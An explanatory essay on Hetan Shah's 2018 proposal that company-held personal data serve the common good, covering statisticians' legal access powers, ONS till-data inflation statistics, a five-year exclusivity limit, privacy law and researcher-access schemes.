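# Hetan Shah's 2018 proposal that personal data should serve the common good

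## What Shah proposed in 2018, and why

In *Use our personal data for the common good* (2018), a short comment in the journal *Nature*, Hetan Shah argues that the data companies collect on people should serve society as a whole as well as the companies' own profit. He makes two proposals, one about access for official statisticians and one about how long a company may keep data to itself.

Shah was executive director of the Royal Statistical Society, a London-based professional body for statisticians, from 2011 to 2019. Since February 2020 he has been chief executive of the British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences. He is not a statistician, and described himself as "more of a policy person" in November 2017 when he gave evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee for *Algorithms in decision-making*.

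The account below draws on an extract of Shah's comment published by The Living Library, an online collection of writing on governance, and on an interview he gave to Research Professional News in May 2018. It does not draw on the full text in *Nature*. Shah's mention in the extract that the biologist John Sulston "died earlier this month" dates the comment to March 2018, when Sulston died.

### The scandal behind the comment

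That month the press was reporting heavily on Facebook and Cambridge Analytica, a data-analytics company that worked for political campaigns. Jeni Tennison of the Open Data Institute, a British organisation that promotes access to data, described the facts as then understood. Around 270,000 Facebook users accepted payment to use an app called thisisyourdigitallife, which included a personality test, and gave it permission to read their Facebook data, such as their likes and posts. Where people had kept the default privacy settings, the app also collected data about the users' friends, so it reached more than 50 million people. Its maker, Global Science Research, claimed to want the data for research but reportedly sold it to Cambridge Analytica. Tennison could not tell whether anyone had used the data to profile voters or target advertisements at them, or whether such methods work.

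The data left Facebook through an outsider who claimed to want it for research. Shah's proposals would also send company data to outsiders for research. He attaches conditions that he hopes would keep out another company like Global Science Research, but any assessment of his argument has to address this uncomfortable resemblance.

### The argument and the two proposals

Shah does not number his premises. Put in order, they run roughly as follows:

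1. Data science can do a great deal of public good.
2. It can go on doing so only while the public supports it.
3. That support depends on the trustworthiness of the institutions that use data.
4. While private companies alone control large stores of data, much of the good that the data could do goes undone.
5. Governments should therefore use law and new institutions to open the data to public uses.

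Shah first proposes that governments should pass laws giving national statistical offices anonymised access to large private-sector data sets, under openly specified conditions. He also proposes that technology companies should be able to use the data they gather for only a limited time, perhaps five years. The data would then pass to a national charitable corporation that could give certified researchers access.

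Shah's examples of data science doing good support his proposal less than one might expect. His *Nature* comment mentions better public services and the tracking of modern slavery. He had earlier told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee about satellite images that reveal sites of slavery and drones that deter elephant poachers. Neither of these uses requires companies' records about their customers. *Big data for good*, a 2018 editorial in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, gives a closer example by describing how technology companies' data can supplement scant public statistics and help authorities decide where to act first in an emergency.

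The claim about public support goes back to an earlier *Nature* column by Shah, *The DeepMind debacle demands dialogue on data*, written in 2017 after a regulator ruled against a London hospital trust over patient records. "Without public approval, advances in how we use data will stall," he wrote. This seems truer of public schemes than of commercial ones. A minister can drop a scheme that voters dislike, whereas companies have mostly needed only people's acquiescence to collect their data. David Hand, a statistician at Imperial College London and a former president of Shah's society, observes in *Aspects of Data Ethics in a Changing World* (2018) that people commonly accept the terms of a service by default, without reading them.

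Shah writes about trustworthiness where many people would write about trust. Good publicity may raise people's trust in an institution for a while without making the institution itself more trustworthy. Hand asks that the data, the methods, the analysts and the organisations that employ them each prove worthy of trust. An institution could meet that standard and still face suspicion. Shah seems aware of this, since in the 2017 column he asks institutions to "show themselves trustworthy in the eyes of the public" as well as to obey the law.

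Shah's argument depends mainly on the premise about private control. In the interview with Research Professional News, he pictured technology companies that had gathered "very valuable personal data sets" and, 15 or 20 years on, still let nobody else use them. Hand explains that data, unlike coal, can be used any number of times without being used up, so shutting others out forgoes uses that would have left the data intact. The Nuffield Foundation's *Value of data Policy Implications Report* (2020) likewise infers that wider access would probably release considerable untapped value. This inference is drawn from the nature of data and doesn't estimate the size of the loss. It also doesn't account for the effect on the company, for which data may be worth much less once rivals have it too. Phil Howard, in a July 2018 commentary on democratizing data, goes further than Shah and treats the Cambridge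 Analytica affair as a symptom of the "effective monopoly" of a few firms over information that matters to public life.

Even if one accepts all of this, the conclusion holds only if opening the data does more good than harm and does not erode the public support that Shah himself says data science depends on.

### What the terms mean

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Hand notes that this covers the network addresses of computers and the identifiers of mobile phones. Anonymised data has been altered so that nobody can reasonably identify the people in it. In practice, the two are hard to separate. Hand points out that anyone who can match the data against a second data set can often identify people even after their names have been removed,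 and he doubts that "identifying information" is a meaningful category at all.

This matters because the proposals protect people in different ways. A national statistical office, the public body that produces a country's official statistics (in the UK, the Office for National Statistics), would see only anonymised data. The extract contains no mention of anonymisation for the charitable corporation. Protection there depends on certified researchers, whom some authority has approved to use protected data and who must answer for how they use it.

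Shah uses both "the common good" and "public good" to mean benefit to society as a whole. Economists define a "public good" more narrowly, as something like street lighting that is not depleted by use and that nobody can stop others from using. Company data is not depleted by use either, but the company can stop others from using it, which is what Shah objects to.

A data steward is a body that looks after data for the benefit of others and is accountable for how people use it. *Data Stewardship Decoded* (2025) describes stewards as connecting the companies that hold data with the public or civic groups that want to put it to new uses. One such arrangement is the data trust, in which an independent party governs access on agreed terms. Shah's charitable corporation would be much like a data trust, except that the law would require companies to hand over their data after about five years of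 exclusive use.

### Ownership, benefit and control

Three claims are easy to confuse: that the public owns the data, that the public should benefit from it, and that a steward should control it. A person can accept any one of them without accepting the others.

Shah does not claim in the extract that the public owns the data. He calls the companies "data owners" and wants their ownership to end. He does say the data would "revert" to the national corporation, which could suggest that the public owned it first, since property normally reverts to a previous owner. But his comparison is with intellectual property, and when a patent expires, everyone is free to use the invention without the state becoming its owner.

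The law would not have helped Shah much if he had claimed ownership. Hand quotes a European Commission assessment that "personal data cannot be 'owned' in the EU", and argues that ownership fits data badly because a person's genetic data also describes their relatives, and someone who sells data can keep a copy. Some writers believe that people own the data about themselves. Shah could hardly welcome that view, because individual owners could refuse researchers access, and Hand, a statistician, warns that refusals distort data sets and lead to false conclusions.

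Shah claims that the public should benefit from personal data, both in his title and when he asks how to secure the use of data "for the public good rather than for purely private gain". His proposal for statistical offices requires no stronger claim, because companies would keep and use their data while statisticians also had access to it. The claim leaves open who decides what counts as a benefit. Hand gives the awkward example of a corporation that says the public gains whenever it promotes its product.

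Only Shah's second proposal involves control by a steward, and he is not entirely clear about who the steward is. He ends by saying that technology companies would move from being data owners to being data stewards, but in his scheme the charitable corporation looks after the data for other people's benefit. Perhaps he means that a company that must eventually hand over its data is already holding it for others. If so, the company is a steward only in a weak sense, because nothing in the extract limits what it may do with the data in the meantime. In the interview he spoke of data "held in some kind of collective way", which fits the corporation much better than the companies.

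### Would wider sharing restore trust?

Shah worried that algorithms, artificial intelligence and machine learning could lose public support. He told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that his society saw their position as "slightly akin" to the debates over genetically modified food. Any innovation needs a public licence to operate, he said, and "if we get the democratic accountability wrong, we will lose that licence".

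He made the comparison four months before the Facebook story broke, and he was talking about algorithms, not about companies sharing data. It works well enough as a warning about data sharing too, but it gives no reason to share more. Shah's remedy was greater transparency and accountability, which a company or a hospital can provide without sharing any records.

In the Cambridge Analytica affair, a company was profiting from what it knew about people, and that information had reached strangers without most of those people knowing. People had reason to be angry about both. Shah's proposals address the profiting, but they could easily worsen the problem of personal information reaching strangers without people's knowledge.

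Tennison thought there was a strong case for secure access to personal data for research, and she feared a "data wasteland" in which people withdraw their data even from uses that serve the public. But past failures of researcher access had convinced her that looking like a researcher is not enough to justify access. Even a researcher whom a data steward has checked carefully may break the agreement, so she argued that regulators must inspect both stewards and researchers. She also attributed part of the outrage to the secrecy of the sharing, which she thought a public record of who has which data, and for what purpose, would ease. Shah's certified researchers and openly specified conditions partly address these concerns, but the extract does not mention regular inspection by a regulator, which is probably the most expensive of her recommendations.

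The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published a very different reaction. In *The Backlash Against Sharing Social Media Data Is Bad for Science*, its analyst Joshua New regretted that members of Congress had questioned Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, almost entirely about privacy and business motives. New thought they had lost sight of how valuable Facebook's data is to scientific research. Shah agrees with New about that value, but they disagree about the law. New worried that the hearings would encourage European-style legislation that could undermine the digital economy, while Shah wanted new legislation to open the data up. New also treats the backlash mainly as an obstacle to science. If Shah is right that research depends on public support, the backlash is evidence about whether that support exists.

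Health researchers took a position closer to Shah's. Lawler, Morris and colleagues (2018) saw the scandal as a turning point in the public's trust in big data. In *A roadmap for restoring trust in Big Data*, they called for a social contract that made citizens, as the donors of data, central to decisions.

Polls from the time were mixed on whether the public would accept wider sharing. In a 2018 poll by Nesta, a British innovation foundation, 73 per cent of people said they would share their personal data to improve public services if there were a simple and secure way to do it. In a YouGov poll for the Open Data Institute, which Tennison cites, only 37 per cent of British adults said they would share data about their background and health preferences to advance academic understanding. The two polls asked different questions, and Nesta's was conditional on security, which people doubt after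 a scandal.

*Citizens, Research Ethics Committee Members and Researchers' Attitude Toward Information and Consent* (2021) reports a survey about the use of health data in research. Respondents had to say which was more important, that each person can easily decide whether research uses their data or that researchers can easily get the data. Of 387 citizens, 61.5 per cent chose individual decision and 37.5 per cent chose researchers' access. Of 66 researchers, 69.7 per cent chose access. Forced choices exaggerate differences, and the sample of researchers is small. Still, the people most likely to favour a scheme like Shah's weigh access and individual choice differently from the people whose data it would use, and the extract describes no way for those people to refuse.

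Britain had already tried something similar with care.data, a scheme for collecting and sharing patients' records in England. According to *You hoped we would sleep walk into accepting the collection of our data*, a study of the controversy, many citizens suspected that the government would misuse or sell the records. Many also wanted to believe that sharing could serve the common good, "as long as it's used by the right people for the right reasons", in one person's words. *Giving something back* (2019), a review of research on British and Irish attitudes to the use of patient data, reports a hypothesis that care.data failed because it lacked a "social licence", the approval that people give to an organisation whose motives they find trustworthy. That supports Shah's premise about trust, but it also counts against assuming that a public purpose will earn trust by itself, since care.data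 had one.

People's willingness to share data may depend more on who receives it than on what it is for. *Public Perceptions of Personal Data Spaces for Citizen-Centered Health Data Governance* (2026), a Belgian survey, asked people how willing they would be to share data in various imagined situations. The type of recipient made a considerably larger difference than the purpose. Among non-commercial uses, it made no detectable difference whether the benefit went to the public or to the person sharing. Answers about imagined situations are weak evidence of what people would do, and Belgium in 2026 is a different setting from Britain in 2018. If the pattern holds more widely, Shah was right to spend his few paragraphs on which institutions should have the data. The pattern would also favour his first proposal over his second, because people can judge a statistical office by its record, whereas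 the charitable corporation would have had to seek the public's trust without one, just after the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

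## Giving official statisticians access to company data

Shah wrote that the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017 already contained the provision he had in mind for his first proposal, and that it would help the Office for National Statistics (ONS) "to assess the economy and society for the public interest". The Act added the provision as new sections of the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007. The power over companies had no track record when Shah recommended it, because it came fully into force on 1 May 2018, after his comment appeared. Parliament approved the principles for using it only that July, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Better Use of Data for Statistics*.

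### What the Act lets statisticians demand

The power belongs to the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics and has the ONS as its executive office. Section 45D of the Act lets the Authority send a written notice to any "undertaking", meaning a charity or any business, whether or not it seeks a profit. Small and micro businesses are exempt. The Cabinet Office's *Introduction of new powers for access to identified data* (2015), an assessment of the plan's likely costs and benefits, estimated that the power would apply to about 40,000 businesses, less than 1 per cent of the total.

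The notice specifies the information, or the kind of information, that the company must supply and sets one or more deadlines. It can also prescribe the format and require the company to consult the Authority before changing how it collects, organises or stores the data. For example, a supermarket might have to talk to statisticians before redesigning its product codes. This intrudes on how a firm runs itself, but without it statisticians could mistake a change in the firm's records for a change in the economy.

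The Authority may send a notice only if it needs the information for its own functions, mainly producing official statistics and statistical research. The company must comply unless doing so might prejudice national security or would breach data protection law or certain prohibitions in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Commercial confidentiality is not an exception, and section 45E provides that a company supplying data under a notice breaches no duty of confidence, even if a contract forbids disclosure.

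A company that ignores a notice without a reasonable excuse, or knowingly or recklessly supplies false information, commits an offence punishable by a fine. Directors or managers who consented to the offence are also guilty of it. A government department that refuses a request is not fined, but the Authority can lay the request and the department's reply before Parliament.

The Authority may use the data it receives only for its functions. It needs the company's consent to use them in providing statistical services or to pass personal information to outside researchers.

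Most of the "openly specified conditions" that Shah wanted are in a separate document, the UK Statistics Authority's *Statistics Statement of Principles and Code of Practice on changes to data systems* (2020). The Authority promises to consult a company before issuing a notice, to look for alternative sources, and to keep the company's costs in proportion to the benefit. It also promises to publish its requests and the responses by default, to take independent advice on proposals for access, and to use compulsion only as a last resort, after senior people on both sides have talked. The Act requires the Authority to publish such a statement and gives Parliament a say over it, but the Authority need only "have regard" to the statement's principles, which leaves it some room to depart from them.

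### The data need not be anonymous

Shah described the Act as giving statisticians "anonymized access", but section 45D does not require the data to be anonymized. The Cabinet Office wrote of a power to compel disclosure of "identifiable data", and used "identified" in the title of its assessment. It compared the arrangement to a "one way valve" because names and addresses could flow in for statistical purposes, but nobody could take them out to run a public service or pursue an individual.

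The ONS often prefers to receive detailed records and remove the identifying details itself, then check its published results to make sure that nobody can pick out a person or a firm. In evidence that Robert Chote, as chair of the UK Statistics Authority, sent to MPs in August 2023, the ONS explained that much of the value of new data sources comes from linking them, which is harder and less accurate without a common identifier. It added that suppliers can make data less useful when they scramble or aggregate it to protect privacy.

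Shah may have meant this, since the public would see only anonymous results. But his summary leaves out the stage at which a state body holds people's names. Anyone who supported his proposal believing that statisticians would never see personal data would have supported something milder than the Act.

### Supermarket till data

The most developed British example is the use of supermarket sales records to measure inflation. A supermarket's tills record every sale, and a loyalty card can link a sale to a particular shopper, but the ONS receives only totals. Each row of its data gives the total spending on one product, and the number sold, in one shop over a stated period. The ONS has published an invented example row, in which a Rotherham shop sells 3,000 six-packs of Jazz apples for £7,000, or about £2.33 a pack, in a week of January 2026. The row contains no information about who bought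 them.

The ONS then turns rows like this into a price index:

1. Staff assign each product to a category, choosing from suggestions that a computer makes.
2. For each product, the ONS adds up spending and quantities across a region over the first three full weeks of the month. It divides one by the other to get the average price that people paid.
3. It adjusts for size, so that a tin that shrinks at the same price counts as dearer.
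4. It removes implausible prices, such as a fourfold jump, and clearance sales from which few shoppers benefit.
5. It compares prices across a 25-month window, using a method that gives more weight to products on which people spend more. As the ONS explains, it needs such a method because the products on the shelves change every month.

The new method takes loyalty-card prices into account. If one shopper buys grapes for £2 and another pays £1 with a loyalty card, it records an average of £1.50. The old method ignored the loyalty price because price collectors had no way of knowing how many people paid it.

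In January 2026 the ONS confirmed that it would use till data in the headline inflation figures from March. Daily Research News Online's *ONS Confirms New Inflation Stats Approach, from March* (2026) reports that some 300 million price points a month would replace 25,000 that collectors had recorded in shops. According to GB News' *Inflation data to be revamped in ONS overhaul as Tesco Clubcard*, the new data would have lowered consumer price inflation by an average of only 0.03 percentage points between January 2019 and June 2025. This could mean that the collectors had been doing a good job. The difference may have been larger in particular months, though, and the main gain is probably more detail, for instance about regions or individual foods.

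Official inflation figures have improved, but outsiders can no longer examine the underlying prices in the same way. The ONS used to publish the individual price quotes behind its food, drink and tobacco figures, which researchers could analyse. Its agreements with the retailers require it to stop. After asking users what they needed, it plans to publish regional indices and the spread of prices instead.

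Till data are a good but slightly misleading example of the benefits of Shah's first proposal. The ONS receives them without any information about customers, so they show how company data can serve the public when the privacy risk is close to nil. They provide little evidence about the riskier cases, in which statisticians would need records of individual people.

### Agreement or compulsion?

The supermarkets seem to have supplied their data by agreement. The ONS describes meetings, test data that both sides refined, and then a signed data-sharing agreement. The ONS reported in Chote's evidence that it used around 700 data sources in 2023, most prominently from public bodies but also from companies, including data on financial transactions and household energy use. It had worked with the payment companies Vocalink and Pay.UK to produce anonymised statistics on direct debits, which show how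 much people pay for expenses such as bills and mortgages and how often the payments fail.

The evidence includes no count of notices served on companies, and none seems to have been published elsewhere. The ONS publishes a monthly report of the datasets it has acquired. Adding a count of notices would be useful, because without one outsiders can't tell whether compulsion really is a last resort.

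Even a count of notices served on companies would be hard to interpret. medConfidential's *NHS Digital Data Release Register* records a planned supply of identifiable waiting-list data to the Authority, and lists the parallel power to serve notices on public bodies as the legal basis. Such a notice may only give legal cover to a supplier that was already willing. An absence of notices would not prove that the power had no effect, because a company that knows statisticians can compel it to share data has a reason to agree without a notice.

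Alberto Alemanno, a professor of EU law at HEC Paris, argued in *Big data for good* (2018) that voluntary sharing was not enough. He observed that companies share data mostly where they expect to benefit, such as through research insights, access to a new market or good publicity, and that the resulting projects stay small and confined to particular fields. He argued that voluntary principles, such as those the OECD was then drafting with Mastercard's support, would leave every decision to the companies.

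This argument is especially strong for statistics. A monthly inflation figure needs the same data every month, and a company that shares data for publicity can stop when the publicity fades. But Alemanno doubted that mandating release would be enough, because public bodies also had to learn to use what they received. The ONS's experience with till data supports his view. It spent several years developing its methods, and GB News reports that the change came a year late.

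Other countries had legislated before Britain did. The Cabinet Office noted that Statistics Canada could obtain records from any business, that New Zealand's statisticians could require information from anyone able to provide it, and that Irish law gave statisticians access to mobile phone companies' data. The European Union's rules, as they stood in 2015, gave national statistical offices prompt and free access to administrative records, the files that organisations keep when running a service. Those were the rules Britain was trying to catch up with, but the EU amended its statistics regulation in 2024, so they are no longer the current ones.

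### Objections

Companies can object that they bear the cost while everyone enjoys the benefit. The Cabinet Office wanted firms to supply data free of charge. It accepted that they might have to train staff, check the data and pay for secure transmission, but it did not estimate these costs. It replied that statisticians could send out fewer surveys. The ONS can already compel businesses to answer surveys under a 1947 law, and the Cabinet Office estimated that answering them costs businesses about £24 million a year. The saving must be smaller than that, because the Cabinet Office expected some surveys to continue. The case for the power therefore rests mainly on better statistics. The Cabinet Office's assessment also recognised that free official statistics might compete with the products of firms that sell data, but it left the remedy for later.

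Commercial secrecy is a more serious worry for most firms, because the Act overrides duties of confidence. A rival could learn a lot from a supermarket's prices and sales in each shop. The ONS therefore withholds shop-level averages, and when it uses till data in an average price, it publishes the figure only if every participating retailer has contributed to it. These precautions look adequate for the retailers, but they mean that researchers lose the price quotes.

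The privacy objections apply mainly to data about individuals. While taking evidence for *The Right to Privacy* (2022), MPs on the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee raised a warning from the researcher Ben Goldacre, much like Hand's, about health records in which codes replace names. John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, thought such data was safe enough for some projects but not for others. He added that even in a secure research setting, "at some point you still have to trust the researchers". People also have to trust the statisticians who hold company data, which may still have names attached.

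Some people will fear surveillance more than carelessness. The uses the Cabinet Office foresaw included tracing people's journeys to work from mobile phone data and predicting from electricity readings whether a home is occupied. Statisticians would use the readings to count empty homes, but a benefit investigator would want to know which homes were empty. The defence is that the ONS is independent of ministers, can't use its data for operational purposes, and faces criminal penalties if it unlawfully discloses personal information. Most company data have weaker protection. But, as Chote's evidence acknowledges, the law permits disclosure in limited circumstances, such as where another law requires it. A future Parliament could widen those circumstances after the data had been collected.

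The last objection is that company data describe a company's customers, who may differ from the population. Alemanno calls the people missing from such data "data invisibles" and says they are disproportionately migrants, women, children, and people in rural areas and slums. A government that relied on company data alone could overlook the people most in need of its help. Official statisticians are well placed to notice the gaps, because they can compare company data with censuses and surveys. The till data will cover only about half of the grocery market at first, and the ONS will keep collecting prices by hand for the other half. Company data will therefore supplement traditional methods, not replace them, and the savings will be smaller than enthusiasts hope.

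## Limiting how long companies may keep data to themselves

Shah's first proposal would require companies to share data with statisticians but would change nothing else for the companies. His second would end their exclusive control of the data after about five years. A national charitable corporation would then take over the data and could open it, under scrutiny, to certified researchers.

In the extract, Shah does not explain who would run the corporation, pay for it or certify the researchers. He also leaves it unclear whether a company would have to stop using the data after five years or only lose exclusive use of it. His wording in *Nature* suggests that the company would have to stop, which would be awkward for many services, since people expect an online album to keep showing their photographs from 2012. A milder rule would be easier to defend, and the comparison with drug patents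 that he made to Research Professional News points to one, because a firm can still make a drug after its patent expires.

### Patents and the genome

Shah warned of companies keeping data to themselves for 15 or 20 years. A patent normally lasts 20 years from the date of application, so treating data exactly like drug patents would produce the delay he warned about. His five-year limit is much stricter than his comparison to drug patents implies.

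Patents also require early disclosure, which Shah's scheme does not. In *Why Data Should Be Shared*, a 2025 article for the IMF, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, who studies internet regulation at Oxford, explains that inventors get temporary exclusive use of an invention only if they share its details. Rivals can therefore study a patented invention years before they may copy it. Under Shah's scheme, a company could keep its data entirely to itself for five years, and after that only certified researchers would see it.

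The state can let patents lapse because it grants them. Companies have exclusive use of their customer records because they keep them on their own servers, rather than by state grant, so a law ending that exclusivity would have to make them hand over data.

The patent analogy is weakest in accounting for people's own wishes. An expiring patent affects the company and the public, but personal data also concerns the people it describes. Some of them may want their data deleted, but when the exclusive-use period ended, a second organisation would acquire it. Mayer-Schönberger also favours laws that compel access, but especially for data that is not personal.

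Shah's other model is John Sulston, who campaigned for the Human Genome Project to be open to scientists while a competitor, Celera, tried to sequence the genome first and keep the data proprietary. Genes that Celera sequenced first and kept to itself were cited in 20 to 30 per cent fewer research papers than genes the public project released, and led to fewer diagnostic tests. This is better evidence of the harm done by private control than anything in Shah's extract. However, the public project released its sequences within a day or two, so the comparison gives little idea of what a release after five years would achieve. Sulston's side also published its own data, which its scientists had agreed to release, and never had to take Celera's.

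A proposal from public health is a closer parallel to the time limit. Chandramohan, Shibuya and colleagues (2008), in *Should Data from Demographic Surveillance Systems Be Made More Widely Available*, discussed 38 research sites, mostly in Africa and Asia, that record births, deaths and migration in a defined population. They proposed that investigators should have the data to themselves for at most 18 to 24 months, after which any bona fide research group could use it. They expected the deadline to improve the data, because investigators who knew others would analyse it would check it more carefully and publish sooner.

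Basia Żaba, Robert Snow and Fred Binka replied in the same article that the main obstacles were technical, managerial and financial. Many sites had decades-old data systems, incomplete documentation and too few programmers to fix them. They also feared that scientists in poor countries would do the hard work of collecting data while better-equipped researchers elsewhere analysed it. They noted that even public funding did not guarantee prompt release. The World Health Survey collected data in 2002 that outsiders could not use until 2007.

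Technology companies have plenty of programmers who could document their data, but a company that hands over data unwillingly has little reason to explain what its columns mean. A law like the one Shah proposed would have to require documentation as well as data, and the charity would need staff able to judge the documentation's quality.

### An invented example

Suppose Maya uses a running app that records her route, speed and heart rate on 1 June 2020. She deletes her account in 2022. In 2023 the company uses the runs it still holds to train a model that predicts injuries. The exclusive-use period for Maya's 2020 run ends on 1 June 2025. What happens then depends on what the company did with her data when she deleted her account.

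| In 2022 the company | In June 2025 the charity receives | The company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| erased Maya's run | other people's runs from 1 June 2020, with nothing about Maya | a model trained without her run, and exclusive use of the runs recorded since |
| removed her name but kept the run | a nameless run that starts and ends at her front door | a model trained partly on her run, and exclusive use of the runs recorded since |

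If the company erased Maya's data, the charity's collection lacks people who left the service, and they may differ from those who stayed. If the company kept it, the charity has a record that Maya thought was gone and that a neighbour could probably recognise as hers.

In both cases the company keeps the model. Shah's proposal covers the data that companies gather, but the extract does not extend it to what they build from that data. Mayer-Schönberger's example of Google's spellchecker suggests how much this matters. Google trained it about 20 years ago on billions of users' typing errors, which no competitor could match. If Google had handed over the errors after five years, it would still have had the spellchecker and the customers it attracted.

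The company also always has exclusive use of its latest five years of data, because the five years are counted separately for each record. By June 2026 it has handed over another year of old runs and recorded another year of new ones. A drug firm's patent on a product expires once, and competitors can then make the same product. The running app's competitors would get nothing, since only researchers may use the charity's collection, and even the researchers would always be five years behind. Parliament could instead set one date for a company to transfer its whole collection, but the company would then have almost no exclusive use of records made just before that date.

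The delay would matter more for some research than for others. A study of how exercise affects health over decades could wait, but researchers who wanted to know what voters saw online before the 2016 American election would have had to wait until 2021, after the next presidential election.

### Privacy law, consent and security

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, whose main rules Britain kept after leaving the EU, lets organisations collect personal data only for specified purposes and keep it no longer than those purposes require. Saving data for research nobody has yet designed seems to conflict with both rules, but the regulation makes exceptions for scientific research with proper safeguards. Research can count as compatible with the original purpose, and an organisation may keep data longer if it does so only for research. The right to have data erased also doesn't apply where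 erasure would seriously impair the research. If a statute backed the scheme, the charity could probably hold the data lawfully.

Getting the data to the charity may be harder. A company should normally delete records it no longer needs, and one that opposed the scheme could delete everything just before the five-year limit. Parliament could require companies to offer data to the charity before deleting it, except where the user had asked for the deletion. But companies would then have to keep personal data that they would otherwise have deleted.

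European courts allow public interests to override a person's wish for erasure. *Embedding European values in data governance* (Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz, 2021) cites the case of a Mr Manni, who wanted a commercial register to remove information about his former company's bankruptcy. The EU's Court of Justice decided that the public's interest in the information came first. The case helps Shah only a little, because a commercial register exists for the public to consult, and data about people's runs is not produced for that purpose.

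Maya agreed to let an app record her runs, but not to let a charity pass those records to strangers. One answer to this objection is that she had little say over the company's own uses either, and that many people would prefer research to advertising. *Unlocking the promise of UK health data*, an article on a possible charitable trust for family doctors' records, quotes an interviewee who would be unhappy about a company "spamming me with marketing" but happy to help "the population health". However, the interviewees were discussing patients' records and felt grateful to the NHS, and users of a running app may feel no such gratitude.

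A better answer is to tell people about the transfer and let them refuse. Researchers would lose some data, and those who refused might differ from the rest. But Shah's premise is that research depends on public support, and the charity would probably lose that support if people could not refuse.

A single store of the nation's old data would also attract thieves, and it would give police or ministers one place to ask for information. The best way to reduce these risks is to leave the data where it is. The charity could decide who gets access, and researchers could work on the data in a secure computer system without taking copies away. Shah's word "revert" suggests moving the data, but his aims don't require that. If the company ran the system, researchers would depend on the company they were studying, so an independent operator would be better.

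### Property and the incentive to collect

Companies would probably call the scheme confiscation, but personal data has no owner in EU law, so they would have a stronger case if they relied on their contracts, their trade secrets and the money they spent gathering the data. Legislators can reply that firms already accept duties to disclose information as a condition of doing business. Since January 2019, for example, New York City has required companies such as Uber and Lyft to report the time, place, fare and route of each trip. Five years of exclusive use is also a substantial concession to firms that paid to collect the data. Some claims would remain, especially where old records reveal how a current product works.

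A company might also collect less data if it had to give it up. This seems unlikely for much personal data, because the app cannot show Maya her route without recording it, and because the recent data the company would keep to itself is usually the most useful for advertising. The incentive to collect is more likely to weaken for data that takes a long time to become valuable, such as a firm's long-term study of its customers' health. Mayer-Schönberger argues that compulsory access can even encourage firms to make better use of data, since they could no longer profit merely by holding it. That argument applies better to sharing data with competitors than to Shah's scheme, in which a firm's rivals would not see its data.

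### What researchers have been able to get

Even a willing company can find it hard to give researchers data. In July 2018 Social Science One, an academic initiative funded by charitable foundations, invited researchers to apply for Facebook data about web links that people had shared. Applicants needed approval from their university's ethics board and had to pass a separate legal and ethical review, and their universities had to sign a data agreement. Shah had much the same kind of certified researchers in mind.

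Facebook then took nearly twenty months, ten times longer than expected, to produce a data set similar to the one it had promised. This was supposed to be the easy data set because it contained no records of individuals. It covered about 38 million links and showed how many people of each type had seen or responded to each one. To protect users' privacy, Facebook added statistical noise, meaning small random errors that hide any one person's behaviour. It also included only links that people had shared publicly about 100 times or more, so researchers could not use the data to study rumours that circulated in small groups.

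Legal caution after the Cambridge Analytica scandal probably caused some of the delay, and a clear statute could reduce that caution. Shah's corporation would still face the technical work, with data from many companies, some of them uncooperative. The five-year wait would at least give the corporation and the companies time to prepare.

The European Union has since made access a legal duty. According to the European Commission's *FAQs* (2025), the Digital Services Act lets "vetted researchers" request non-public data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The researchers must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The research must concern "systemic risks" to the EU, such as illegal content or harm to elections. A regulator in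 the country where the platform is based has 80 working days to decide on a request, though it can take longer if it gives reasons. A platform may ask for changes, but its commercial interests are not automatically a ground for refusal.

These rules have been in force since 29 October 2025. They avoid two of the main difficulties with Shah's scheme: researchers need not wait five years, and they can work in a secure system without anyone building a national store. But the rules cover only the largest platforms and a limited range of questions. Someone who wanted to use data about Maya's runs to study heart disease would probably have no right to it.

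The start has been slow. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). One team, which included two people who had taken part in a trial of the procedure, applied for TikTok data on the day the application website opened. The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) reports that the request failed on five of seven points. Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), citing a conference talk, says that regulators had not approved any request for non-public data by mid-September. It is too early to call the law a failure, but the legal right has not yet given researchers quick access to data.

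Meanwhile, access by other routes has narrowed, much as Shah feared. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that Twitter, now X, ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for monitoring its platforms, the following year. A British taskforce's report, with Boutopoulou as lead author, recommends a body much like Shah's corporation. Gardener (2026), in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*, describes it as an independent body, set up by law, that could help to accredit researchers and manage secure access to social media data. The taskforce wants the body mainly for research into online harms, for which five-year-old data would often be too old. Boutopoulou notes that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 already contains powers to create rules for researchers'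 access, but the body's funding, governance and technical design remain undecided.

### Reception and related ideas

Searches turned up no published reply to Shah's comment. Neither The Living Library nor Research Professional News assessed the proposal. Several scholars have since developed similar ideas, apparently independently of Shah.

In *The Public Trust in Data* (2021), the legal scholar Aziz Huq starts from an old common-law doctrine under which the state holds resources such as navigable waters in trust for the public. Huq wants American states and cities to do the same with personal data, beginning with data about people's locations. The public would be the beneficial owner, so the trust would have to manage the data for the public's benefit, but companies could keep it on their own machines. The trust could charge companies for commercial use. It could also forbid some uses, such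 as training facial recognition systems on people's photographs, and require others, such as tracking contagious disease. Courts could overrule the state if it neglected its duties.

Huq's trust would apply from the start, while Shah would let companies use data as they liked, within the general law, for the first five years. Huq also has a better answer to the fear of state surveillance, since officials would have no direct access to data in private hands. But legislators would have to do more under Huq's scheme. They would have to accept public ownership and then oversee companies' everyday uses of data, whereas under Shah's they would only have to set a time limit and found a charity.

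Zygmuntowski and colleagues argue for "public data commons", in which public bodies bring together data from citizens and companies and look after it for everyone's benefit. They contrast this model with cooperatives, in which people choose to pool their data, and with partnerships that companies join voluntarily. They think its success depends largely on who gets access and how much power each participant has. Shah's corporation comes close to this model, though as a charity it might be more independent of government.

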